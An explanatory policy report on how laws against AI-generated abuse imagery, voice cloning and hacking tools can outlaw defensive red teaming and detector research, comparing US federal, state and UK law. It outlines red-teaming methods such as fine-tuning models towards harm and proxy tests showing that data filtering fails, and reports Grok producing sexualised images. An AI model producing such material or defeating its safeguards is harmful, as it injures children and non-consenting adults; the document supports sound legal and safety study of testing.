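# How prohibitions on dangerous AI capabilities can outlaw the defensive research that counters them

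## How a ban on a capability reaches the people who defend against it

Legislatures often forbid the means of causing a harm as well as the harm itself. A country that punishes burglary may also punish carrying burglar's tools, and lawmakers have applied the same reasoning to computer viruses, generators of child abuse imagery and dangerous pathogens. Treaties extend such rules across borders, and AI companies similarly bar customers by contract from using a model to build attacks. Each of these rules is a prohibition on a capability, meaning that it forbids people to make, hold, supply or use something because of the harm it could do.

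People who defend against a dangerous capability often need it themselves. Antivirus companies keep collections of live viruses, and vaccine laboratories grow the organisms they want to protect people from. Defensive research is work meant to detect, measure or prevent the harm that a prohibition targets, and a law drafted with only criminals in mind can make that work a crime. Even a milder law can have a chilling effect, which means that people give up lawful or useful work because they fear liability. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why research on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery of adults (NCII) remains sparse. One is legal barriers to testing safeguards, and the others are legal definitions that differ between countries and the toll on researchers' welfare.

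### What a prohibition can forbid

Some prohibitions cover an act, such as publishing an intimate picture without the subject's consent. Others cover material, so that keeping a file or a vial is an offence. A law can also forbid a tool, meaning a program or device that people could use to do the harm. It can forbid information. Mai and colleagues explain that in England and Wales, possessing a manual on how to create CSAM is an offence, even if the reader never makes an image. Lastly, a prohibition can cover access to a system. Most hacking laws work this way, and so do the restrictions an AI company uses to keep the public away from its riskier models.

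A country may target only some of these. The law in England and Wales bans making, holding and distributing CSAM, as well as the generators that produce it and the manuals. US federal law covers the images but has no offence aimed at generators or manuals, though some states have started to ban generators.

A law can exempt defensive research from a ban and still prohibit supplying the tools it needs. US copyright law bans bypassing the digital locks on software and media, and separately bans supplying tools designed primarily for that purpose. Every three years the government grants exemptions for repair, security research and other activities, but these cover only the act of bypassing. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) likens the result to a country where picking locks is legal but selling lock picks is not, so every locksmith has to make their own. A large company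 can manage under this rule, but a lone researcher who depends on other people's tools may not be able to.

AI models blur the categories further, because it is unclear whether a model's weights are a tool or material. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. Official guidance in England and the United States treats data that a computer can convert into an image as the image itself, so a court that applied this to weights could treat possessing a model as possessing pictures. Mai and colleagues doubt that the guidance extends so simply to weights. A zip file encodes a definite set of images, whereas weights encode a learned function, and one study that tried to extract training images recovered only 109 near copies from 350,000 of the most duplicated examples.

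### What defenders need

A detector is software that recognises forbidden or faked material. Engineers usually train it on examples of what it should catch, so a ban on possessing those examples directly obstructs their work. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery, describes the usual substitute. Developers who are not allowed to hold the images can still receive hashes, which are digital fingerprints used to match a file against a list of known ones. Hashes help to find images that have already been catalogued but do little to detect those that haven't.

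Samples also don't show whether a particular AI model can produce the harm. To find out, testers run an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or can be made to do. They may also do red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission, as a hostile user would, to find its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI red teams often search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Both methods require testers to be able to produce the harmful output, so a successful test may create what the law forbids. Mai and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images, and about 70% complied. This is the most straightforward way to test such services, but it risks producing illegal images.

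Testing a model as its developer released it may not show what users could make it do. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a particular task by training it further on additional data, and a user who has downloaded the weights can do this without the developer seeing. One popular technique needs only a few images and consumer hardware, and stores the changes in a small add-on file. To find out what such a user could achieve, a tester also has to fine-tune the model towards the harm, and may build a forbidden tool in the process.

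Defenders also need attack tools to test their own defences. Companies hire penetration testers to simulate break-ins, so that they can fix weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them. These testers use much the same software as criminal hackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving defenders better access to AI than attackers get, warns that broad restrictions on such capabilities could penalise "white-hat" hackers, potentially tens of thousands of people who look for flaws in order to get them fixed.

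Often the weakness lies in someone else's system, and the defender needs permission to probe it. The main treaty on computer crime, the Budapest Convention of 2001, requires states to outlaw access "without right". According to the explanatory report printed with it in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), testing authorised by the owner falls outside the offence. An outsider who notices a flaw and checks it uninvited has no such protection. The drafters recorded the objection that some intrusions do no damage and even reveal security holes, and they let states adopt a narrower offence. Guinchard, in a chapter on criminal law and security research, argues that lawyers and technologists disagree about which searches count as authorised.

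### Why the wording decides the result

Two laws that ban the same capability can treat the same laboratory differently, depending largely on whether the offence requires bad intent. If it does, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused meant to misuse the tool, so an honest tester should be safe. Without that requirement, the tester's good purpose is a defence only if another clause makes it one.

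Legislators can define a forbidden tool by what it was made for or by what it can do. The negotiators of the Budapest Convention debated this choice at length. They rejected covering only devices designed exclusively or specifically for crime, because prosecutors would face "insurmountable difficulties of proof". They also rejected covering every device that could serve a crime, because guilt would then depend only on the owner's state of mind. They settled on devices designed or adapted "primarily" for an offence. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, this should usually exclude dual-use devices, which have both honest and criminal uses. The negotiators also required a specific intent to commit a computer crime and added a paragraph excluding tools for authorised testing. The treaty therefore gives security testers an unusually generous three separate lines of argument.

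US states differ on whether a ban depends on the maker's intent or on what the tool does. Mai and colleagues contrast a Texas law against AI systems developed or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM, a Tennessee law against tools designed for that purpose, and a Minnesota law on "nudifying" services, which turn an ordinary picture of a person into a nude one. The Minnesota law applies according to what the service does, whatever its maker intended, and exempts services that require real technical or artistic skill from the user. Outside AI, the British government's proposed ban on SIM farms, machines that fraudsters use to send scam texts in bulk, covers devices "capable of" using five or more SIM cards, according to The Stack's *UK moves to ban multi card SIM farms again*. This definition is easy to apply because an officer can count the slots, but it also covers honest owners,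 so the Home Office's *Measures Impacting on Business* allows for people who have a good reason or have made adequate checks.

The protection a purpose defence gives researchers also depends on who must prove the purpose. Under the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person charged with possessing a child abuse image generator has a defence if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but they must "prove" it. For electronic devices used in vehicle crime, the same Act requires the accused only to put forward enough evidence to raise the issue, and the defence then succeeds unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. A researcher with thin records might fail under the heavier burden but succeed under the lighter one, even if their conduct and purpose were the same.

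### A bank's fraud team under three laws

Suppose that criminals have begun to telephone a bank in the voices of its customers. They use voice-cloning software, which takes a short recording of a person and produces new speech in that voice. The bank's fraud team wants a detector that listens to incoming calls and flags the fakes, and it needs thousands of cloned voices to train one. Meanwhile the legislature decides to ban holding voice-cloning software. It has three drafts in front of it:

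- an offence of holding the software "with intent to commit fraud";
- an offence of holding software "made or adapted for" impersonating real people;
- an offence of holding software "capable of" imitating a real person's voice.

| What the team does | "With intent to commit fraud" | "Made or adapted for" | "Capable of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps recordings of scam calls the bank received | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
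| Installs a general speech program that can copy a voice | Lawful | Lawful | Offence |
| Fine-tunes that program to impersonate volunteers | Lawful | Offence | Offence |
| Buys the cloning kit that the criminals use | Lawful | Offence | Offence |

Under the intent-based draft, the team can do all its work. But if the legislature replaced "intent to commit fraud" with "intent to deceive", the team could still train its detector but could no longer test whether unsuspecting call handlers notice cloned voices, because that test is intended to deceive them.

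Under the "made or adapted for" draft, the team loses its best material. It can still produce passable clones with the unmodified general program, which was built for other uses, such as narrating audiobooks. But fine-tuning that program on volunteers' voices to impersonate them counts as adaptation, even if the volunteers consent. The team cannot use the criminals' own kit either. It therefore has to train its detector on clones unlike those the detector will encounter in use, and cannot easily find out how much the detector misses. Criminals, meanwhile, may be able to get around the ban, because if a seller markets the kit as dubbing software, every buyer can argue that it was not made for impersonation.

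The "capable of" draft bans even the general program. The team still has its recordings of past scam calls, but these may be few, and they show only methods that criminals have already used. It might pay a company abroad to generate clones and send the audio, so that it holds only recordings and no software. Whether this is legal depends on how the law defines what it bans. In the British offence on abuse image generators, for instance, the forbidden "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service.

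A clause could be added to this last draft to excuse anyone who held the software to prevent crime. That would make the team's work defensible, but the bank's lawyers will ask who has to prove the purpose. If the accused has to prove it, an employee could be charged and only later cleared, and a cautious bank may drop the project. None of the three drafts settles whether the team may attack the voice-checking system that an outside supplier runs for the bank, which depends on the supplier's permission and on the hacking laws.

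### Ways to let defenders through

An exemption lets some people do what a prohibition forbids to others. The crime-prevention clause in the bank's case is a purpose defence, which the accused may invoke after the fact by showing a legitimate aim. Prior authorisation instead covers only people or bodies approved in advance. The British government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a power of this type, which lets a minister permit organisations to possess an abuse image generator so that they can test what it can do.

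A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, that conduct meeting stated conditions brings no liability. A non-prosecution policy is a public statement by prosecutors that they will not charge certain conduct, even though it remains technically illegal. Companies offer their own form of exemption, called trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public one. Researchers who can get none of these may use a proxy test, which replaces the forbidden content with a lawful stand-in of similar structure. This avoids the prohibition, but the results may not carry over to the real content.

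### The case for strict bans

Impostors can use every one of these openings too. A gang can register a security consultancy and write a research plan, and a thief can steal the login of someone who passed the vetting. *Asymmetry by Design* treats stolen credentials as a foreseeable problem, and pairs wider access for defenders with identity checks, logging and monitoring. If the bank's team succeeds, it will have a library of cloned voices and a finely tuned cloning program, and an accidental leak would give both to the people it is trying to stop. Publishing a detector can also help offenders, who can study it to learn what it misses.

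Legislators also have practical reasons for acting early and broadly. The Budapest Convention's drafters feared a black market in hacking tools and wanted to use criminal law to stop it at the source, before anyone used the tools. Diana Johnson, the British policing minister, argued similarly about devices for stealing cars in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill (Eleventh sitting) Debate* (2025). She said that organised crime groups drive a significant proportion of vehicle theft, and that the new offences require only a reasonable suspicion that someone will use the device in such a theft. If prosecutors had to prove what each owner planned, many offenders would presumably go free. Mai and colleagues describe the same difficulty with image generators, where investigators may seize a device that holds a model but no prompts or pictures to show what the owner intended to do with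 it.

The case for a strict ban depends a good deal on the capability. Voice cloning has plenty of honest uses, and a bank can test it on willing employees, so a law against any tool "capable of" it would block much useful work to make prosecutions easier. A strict ban is easier to justify when the test itself injures someone. Kale and colleagues, who want more safety testing, still call the restrictions on child sexual abuse material "ethical and necessary". No child can volunteer as a subject, and a red team that gets a model to produce the material has made a new illegal image.

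## United States: testing image models for child abuse imagery

US federal law forbids most AI-generated CSAM, but some of it is protected speech. Someone who tests an image model cannot know in advance which kind it will produce, and federal law makes no exception for testers.

### Which images are illegal

In the 1980s the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect CSAM, because of the harm done to the children it shows. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court held that virtual images that show no real child are protected unless they are obscene. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene synthetic depictions of children.

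Courts decide what is obscene under a test from *Miller v. California* (1973). They ask whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that the material appeals to prurient interest, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that these judgements depend on context, so nobody can make them from the image alone. But the category of protected images is probably small. According to an article on Lawfare, a legal affairs site, sexually explicit images of children would count as obscene with only narrow exceptions, such as a journalist's record of abuse in a war zone.

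In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn said that using a computer to turn an ordinary picture of an identifiable child into CSAM has been a federal crime for about 30 years. The appeals courts that have considered these "morphed" images have mostly held that the First Amendment does not protect them, because the child suffers psychological harm and a loss of privacy even if nobody touched the child. Pfefferkorn had also seen the Justice Department bring at least half a dozen obscenity cases over AI images that showed no real child.

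The legal risk to a tester who asks a model for such an image therefore depends on what the model produces. The picture might be obscene, or it might resemble an actual child whose photograph was in the training data. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six synthetic face systems in which every dataset yielded some generated faces that matched real ones, although human reviewers rejected or disputed some of the matches. If the output is illegal, then by Pfefferkorn's account the tester has requested the production of child pornography, the term the statutes still use, and possessed it. Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for much of what their users post, gives no immunity from federal criminal law.

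Kale and colleagues treat any intentional generation of AI CSAM as illegal. This is too broad as constitutional law, but it is a sensible working rule for a company, because arguing that an image was protected speech helps only after prosecutors have taken an interest in it. Online platforms do not try to separate legal from illegal material either. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024), Pfefferkorn predicted that they would report all of it to a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year.

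### Who may hold, train on or generate the material

Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do with CSAM, mainly from a US perspective:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Access hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on it | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
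| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

Hotlines such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM from American platforms, can give other institutions limited, secure access to their archives to build detectors. In some cases, a company may also extract embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an image's content) from CSAM it finds on its own platform and train a detector on those. To access the images directly, the company needs a partnership with a hotline or the police.

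This arrangement makes detection research slow but possible. Thorn is a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani (2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*) that when one of Thorn's models performs worse than expected, the engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review the material.

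Testing a generator is harder still, because not even the hotlines are allowed to do it. Only law enforcement can legally produce the images, and Kale and colleagues warn that it may lack the budget or expertise to assess AI models. Most of the people who know how to test the models are therefore barred from doing so.

The restriction also hinders research that does not look like red teaming. One way to show that a developer trained a model on CSAM is to make the model regenerate that material. Methods that make a model resist harmful fine-tuning often require researchers to train it on the task they want to block. Other researchers are developing invisible changes to photographs that would stop AI software from editing them. To test whether these changes protect children from "nudifying" software, someone has to try the software on a protected picture of a child.

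### What the legal risk has stopped

The best evidence on how companies respond comes from Stanford researchers, who interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025. Pfefferkorn (2025) lists them in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*:

- nine employees of nongovernmental organisations;
- eight staff at online platforms, including AI companies;
- eight groups that provide online training for schools;
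- seven academics;
- six current or former law enforcement officers;
- four state legislators and legislative aides;
- three NCMEC staff and two federal employees;
- two victims, a victim's parent, a victim's lawyer and a teacher.

Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* concluded that legal risk was hindering CSAM red teaming at mainstream AI companies. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees feared going to prison for doing their jobs, while companies feared prosecution and bad publicity.

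Much of the study was about schools, and only eight of the interviewees worked at platforms. The researchers were also unable to interview red-teaming vendors, who might have known how often clients turn this work down. The study is good evidence that the fear exists, but it cannot show how many tests companies have abandoned or how many dangerous models they released as a result.

Rust-Smith said that Thorn would like to do more red teaming itself but does not because it is so unclear which parts are legally risky. Kale and colleagues checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card or system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Only those for OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 reported any evaluation for CSAM. Kale and colleagues acknowledge that the other developers may have run tests without publishing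 them. A company that fears prosecution has good reason not to disclose such tests.

CivitAI, Meta and Microsoft committed in 2024 to Thorn's "Safety by Design" principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how they do this legally.

### A test with children in glasses

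*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers can prevent a model from generating CSAM by removing pictures of children from its training data. Its proxy for CSAM was an image of a child wearing glasses.

The idea behind this defence is that image models combine things they have learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. In the experiment, the researchers replaced "sexually explicit conduct" with "wearing glasses" because glasses, like nudity,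 can affect how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer takes them for a child.

The team first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in a dataset. In a collection of 10,000 labelled images, the best method found 94% of the pictures with children but wrongly flagged 35% of those without. Developers train commercial models on billions of images, so a filter that misses 6% would still leave millions of pictures of children in the training data.

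Next, the researchers trained image models from scratch on two public collections, of 2.3 million and 34.3 million images. For each collection, they trained one model on the full set and another on a version filtered to remove children, keeping all other settings as similar as possible. The most accurate detector was too expensive to use on the larger collection, so they used one that found about 87% of the children. They estimated that filtering left roughly 10,000 pictures of children in the smaller collection and 519,000 in the larger. They then tried to make each model produce an image of a child in glasses, and paid online raters to judge the results.

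To express how hard this was, they calculated how many prompts a user would need for a 95% chance of at least one success. Let *r* be the probability that a single prompt works. A prompt then fails with probability 1 − *r*, and if the attempts are independent, *n* of them all fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

A filter that blocks most attempts can still give weak protection, because a user can try again. If 23% of prompts work, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.77^11, or about 94.4%, after 11 prompts and about 95.7% after 12. A user therefore needs 12 prompts to have at least a 95% chance of success. To raise that number to 1,000, a developer would have to cut the success rate to about 0.3%.

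Filtering made the task harder, but users of the filtered models still needed at most 12 prompts, and only seven with the most effective approach on the larger collection. Raters put the average age of the children at about seven and a half with the unfiltered models and about 15 with the filtered ones. After the researchers allowed for other differences between the images, the gap was at least six years under every approach that left the model unmodified. This could matter because some states punish offences involving younger children more severely, but the output is still illegal because a 15-year-old is a child under CSAM law.

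Even this protection largely disappeared when the team fine-tuned the filtered models on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children. With the smaller collection, a user then needed one more prompt than with the unfiltered model, and with the larger collection, no extra prompts. The children still looked older, but only by about three years. Filtering also had no significant effect on attempts to adapt a model to depict one particular child, although this result rests on only five raters. They all came from the team because the researchers thought it unethical to show paid strangers pictures of identifiable children without the children's consent. Testing was therefore limited even with the lawful substitute.

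The researchers also asked whether a perfect filter would help. They simulated one by testing a model on a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. Prompts alone never produced the character. After fine-tuning on 200 pictures of it, the model produced images of the character wearing glasses in up to 87 of 100 attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection for models that a company keeps on its own servers, and none for models whose weights anyone can download.

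These results are good evidence against relying on filtering. The experiment shows directly that the models still learned to draw children, which filtering is meant to prevent. That finding doesn't depend much on whether the rest of the picture shows glasses or something illegal.

The number of prompts is much less transferable. Glasses are a small, common object, and they may be easier or harder for a model to add to a child than sexual content. The filter also removed children without checking for glasses, so some of the children it missed may have been wearing them. Kale and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller experiment by training models on blonde people without glasses and people with other hair colours who wore glasses. The models still produced some blondes in glasses, and the success rate rose from about 0.1% with 750 training pictures of glasses to 1.5% with 1,000. In a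 similar test with black hair, however, a different way of generating the images raised the rate to 27% with only 250. A proxy test can therefore understate a model's abilities if the testers use a weak method.

A proxy also cannot test safeguards that respond to the forbidden content. Commercial services try to refuse requests for CSAM and run classifiers that scan the output. A picture of a child in glasses triggers neither safeguard, so a company would learn nothing from this experiment about whether its refusals and classifiers work. A good result would not prove a model safe either, because a model that cannot put glasses on a child may still be able to produce other combinations.

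### State laws on tools and the Arkansas exemption

States add their own offences to the federal ones. OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) cites Enough Abuse's count of 45 states with laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. The states enacted more than half of these laws in 2024 and 2025.

The Texas, Tennessee and Minnesota laws on tools would each treat a tester differently. Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes an open model towards producing CSAM to find out what an offender could do with it. The laboratory has a good argument under the "sole intent" wording in Texas, because it wants to measure a danger. Tennessee's law depends on what the tool was designed for and covers mere possession, so it arguably applies to the fine-tuned model as soon as the model exists. The laboratory would have to argue that it designed the model for research.

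Minnesota's law applies to people who own or control a nudifying service and offer or advertise it to users. It probably doesn't cover a laboratory that doesn't offer or advertise its model to users, or an auditor who tests somebody else's service as a user. But either could still face federal charges over the images their tests produce.

Arkansas exempts testing, as Mithani mentions and the text of the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025) confirms. The governor signed the bill on 22 April 2025 as Act 977, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Bill to expand criminal offences*. Mai and colleagues report no exemption at either federal or state level, but their entry for the states should not be a plain "no". They are correct that no American law resembles the British testing defence, under which the government approves organisations in advance.

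The Act extends the state's CSAM offences to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for pictures of a real child. It then exempts images generated during "adversarial testing" carried out in good faith to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems producing such material. The exemption has several conditions:

- It protects an "interactive computer service", a term from Section 230 that broadly means a service giving multiple users access to a server.
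- The testing must take place in a controlled environment.
- The tester must work "in collaboration with an artificial intelligence developer".
- Testing for personal or exploitative purposes, or for purposes unrelated to legitimate AI safety testing, does not qualify.

A company that runs an image generator online could probably use this exemption to test its own model. A university team or a nonprofit would struggle to use it, because it may not be an interactive computer service and would in any case need a developer to work with. Needing a developer's cooperation leaves a serious gap for open models, whose developers may have no interest in helping. The Act doesn't require approval in advance, so a company has to judge for itself whether its test qualifies.

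Arkansas cannot waive federal law, which is the larger weakness of its exemption. A tester who meets every state condition could still face federal charges for the same image. The exemption is therefore useful mainly as a model for Congress, though it also removes the state criminal risk for companies that already have lawyers to assess the federal one.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Calls for reform grew after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The company announced an image-editing feature on Christmas Eve 2025, and users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. Hendrix cites a Reuters count of 102 attempts in ten minutes to put people in bikinis. Grok also produced sexualised images of children. Regulators around the world opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

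In a *New York Times* essay on 12 January 2026, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, Pfefferkorn argued that the scandal showed that testers need protection. Newser quotes the essay's call for immediate congressional hearings and a legal safe harbour for responsible testing.

Grok is an imperfect example for this argument because a tester could have used photographs of consenting adults, rather than CSAM, to discover that it undressed people. xAI also had reason to expect misuse, since Hendrix's interview cites earlier reporting in which about a dozen of its workers described many user requests for CSAM. A safe harbour only helps companies that would test if they could. The blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, on Pixel Envy, supports changing the law but expresses doubt that xAI wants a much safer model.

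Pfefferkorn had already set out the options to Mithani in 2025. The strongest is a narrow federal statute. The Justice Department could instead issue a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute, much as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, or the president could sign an executive order. Either would be quicker than a statute, but a later administration could withdraw it. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, though negotiating them one at a time would not work for a whole industry.

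In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a broader safe harbour to the states, covering good-faith efforts to detect and report child exploitation, preserve evidence, conduct safety research and red team models. It would not protect negligent or reckless conduct. At the federal level, OpenAI asked for clear protections for image-based red teaming, in cooperation with the Justice Department.

In the same document, OpenAI asks states to clarify that trying to create CSAM is a crime even when a model's safeguards block the attempt. This would help prosecutors deal with offenders who repeatedly probe a system. But testers make the same kind of attempts, so they could commit an offence even if the model refused every request. A state that adopted this proposal without the safe harbour would therefore make defensive research legally riskier than before.

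Offenders could exploit any safe harbour by posing as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would make the claim much harder to fake, because a defendant would need an employer or client to confirm it.

The second objection is political. Pfefferkorn describes a feeling in Congress that making red teaming safer would help "Big Tech", which many members would rather punish. The Grok scandal probably strengthened that feeling. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, in *Sexual Exploitation is Exploding via Artificial Intelligence; Congress Needs to Act* (2026), called the episode the latest example of Big Tech's "callousness and carelessness". Pfefferkorn answers that tens of millions of people use these companies' models every day, so the public gains if the companies can find and fix the faults.

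That answer is partly persuasive, but it is harder to meet both objections at once. Requiring testers to have a job or contract with an AI company keeps impostors out by letting the companies control who may test. It would also exclude independent academics and critics whom no company wants to hire, and would do little about open models, which Kale and colleagues identify as the source of most AI-generated abuse material. They propose letting vetted institutions carry out limited, secure evaluations. That could allow a university or nonprofit to test without allowing everyone to, although somebody would have to vet the institutions and prevent leaks.

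Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by December 2026, and the bills closest to the subject deal with other problems. A bill by Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim concerns CSAM in training data, according to Senator Cornyn's office. A House bill listed in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) would prohibit child pornography produced using AI, and the tracker's short description mentions no protection for testers. The *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate in July, would bar the federal government from using certain AI models, according to AIP's summary.

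The Safe Cloud Storage Act is the nearest thing to a safe harbour. It would protect approved cloud companies from civil claims and criminal charges when they store CSAM for law enforcement agencies, according to BillTrack50. The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Safe Cloud Storage Act*. The bill uses the same kind of protection that Pfefferkorn wants for testers, with contracts and security requirements to keep impostors out, but it covers companies that store existing images, not those that test whether a model can make new ones.

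## United Kingdom: a legal defence for authorised testers

The United Kingdom has enacted the kind of exemption that US federal law lacks. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers can approve organisations to test whether AI systems produce child abuse images and some other illegal material. The Act also creates an offence aimed at software built to make such images. But by November 2026 the government had not put the exemption into operation, so nobody could rely on it.

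### The ban on image generators

British law already prohibited AI-generated CSAM, but not the specialised models that produce it. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders take off-the-shelf models, train them on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to find and remove abuse imagery online, found a webpage linking to models that imitated 128 named victims.

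Section 72 of the Act makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSAM or making it easier to create. It also forbids possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create similar offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

The words "for use" exclude a general image model that could produce CSAM but was not built to. The factsheet accordingly says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Mai and colleagues, most of whom work at the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also read the offence as depending on intention.

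That reading protects the developer of an ordinary image generator but gives a tester much less protection. As with Tennessee's law, a laboratory that fine-tunes a model towards CSAM for research has arguably made a forbidden tool. The possession offence is broader, because it depends on what the tool was made for, not on what its current owner intends. A researcher who downloads an offender's model to study it would therefore need a defence. Courts may read the wording more generously, but Mai and colleagues know of no prosecutions that would show how courts interpret it.

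The ban could also obstruct work on detectors. Mai and colleagues describe a method for recognising add-on files that specialise a model in CSAM. The software feeds random noise through the model with the add-on attached, records the model's internal activity, and uses that record to classify the file. This would let a hosting platform screen uploads without generating new abuse images. But testing such a classifier on real CSAM add-ons requires having some of them, which section 72 will make an offence.

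### Defences within the ban

A person charged with the generator offence has a defence if they can prove one of the following:

- They acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
- They belonged to one of the intelligence agencies and acted as part of its work.
- They worked for or assisted Ofcom, the communications regulator, in its online safety functions.
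- They received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.
- They did not know, and had no reason to suspect, that the thing was a generator.

Only the first three defences are available to someone who made or adapted a generator. A company's red team would probably rely on crime prevention, but that defence covers only the charge about the generator. If a test produces an abuse image, the tester may also have committed a separate offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978.

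The Ofcom defence could allow a university laboratory that assists the regulator to hold a generator for that work. The factsheet likens this defence to those in the 1978 Act, which suggests similar protection for any images. The defence would not cover the laboratory's own research unless that research helped with Ofcom's functions.

Other parts of the offence are likely to make companies cautious. If a company commits the offence with a director's or manager's consent, that person is guilty too, so an executive who approves a legally doubtful test takes a personal risk. The offence also applies to what British companies do overseas, so they cannot avoid it by running the test abroad.

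Hosting platforms have separate protection. A platform that unknowingly stores a user's generator commits no offence if it promptly removes the file or disables access once it learns what the file is. This protection covers storing what the user uploaded, so engineers who copied the file to a research computer to improve the platform's detector would probably need one of the other defences.

### What ministers can authorise

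Section 111 lets ministers make regulations that give a defence to people they have authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". The term covers testing, and activities connected with it, to find out whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology could be used to create it. An authorised organisation could therefore examine a model seized from an offender or try to defeat the safeguards on a commercial one.

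The definition fits red teaming well but may not cover everything defenders do. If a company finds that its model can produce CSAM, it might train the model on harmful examples to make it resist doing so. The definition clearly covers testing the model before and after this training, but it covers the training itself only if that counts as "in connection with" the testing. Building a detector from a collection of abuse images seems harder to bring within the definition, because the detector is not a technology for creating them.

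An early version of the Bill allowed ministers to authorise testing only for CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) explained that the government had widened the power to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of adults, and other forms of child abuse such as advice on grooming. Covering grooming advice makes the power relevant to chatbots as well as image generators.

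Section 112 lists the offences to which the regulations can provide a defence. The table applies the list to some things a tester in England might do. The commencement dates come from the Act as it stood on 25 August 2026 and, for the creation of fake intimate images, from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026).

| What the tester does | Is the offence in force? | Can the regulations provide a defence? |
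|---|---|---|
| Generates a realistic child abuse image | Yes | Yes |
| Makes or possesses a generator of child abuse images | No | Yes |
| Keeps a guide to creating AI-generated abuse images | No | Yes |
| Creates a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Yes, since 6 February 2026 | Yes |
| Makes or supplies a generator of fake intimate images of adults | Yes, since 29 June 2026 | Not unless ministers amend the list |

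The entry on guides matters because an exemption that covered testing but not the testers' notes would be of little use. Good testers write down what they did, and a detailed record of how they got round a model's safeguards could amount to instructions for creating CSAM. The Act extends the existing ban on "paedophile manuals" to cover such instructions.

Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, vary, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations may also create offences for breaking the conditions, punishable with a fine. The Act does not settle whether a tester who breaks a condition would also lose the defence. A company's lawyers will want to know this before they let anyone begin testing, because without the defence, a lapse in record-keeping could expose an employee to prosecution for making CSAM, not just a fine.

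### The missing offence on adult image generators

The offence in the last row of the table is section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which section 99 of the new Act inserted. Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a generator of fake intimate images carries up to three years in prison. The court must decide whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the thing to create such images, so a researcher can commit the offence even if they had another purpose in mind.

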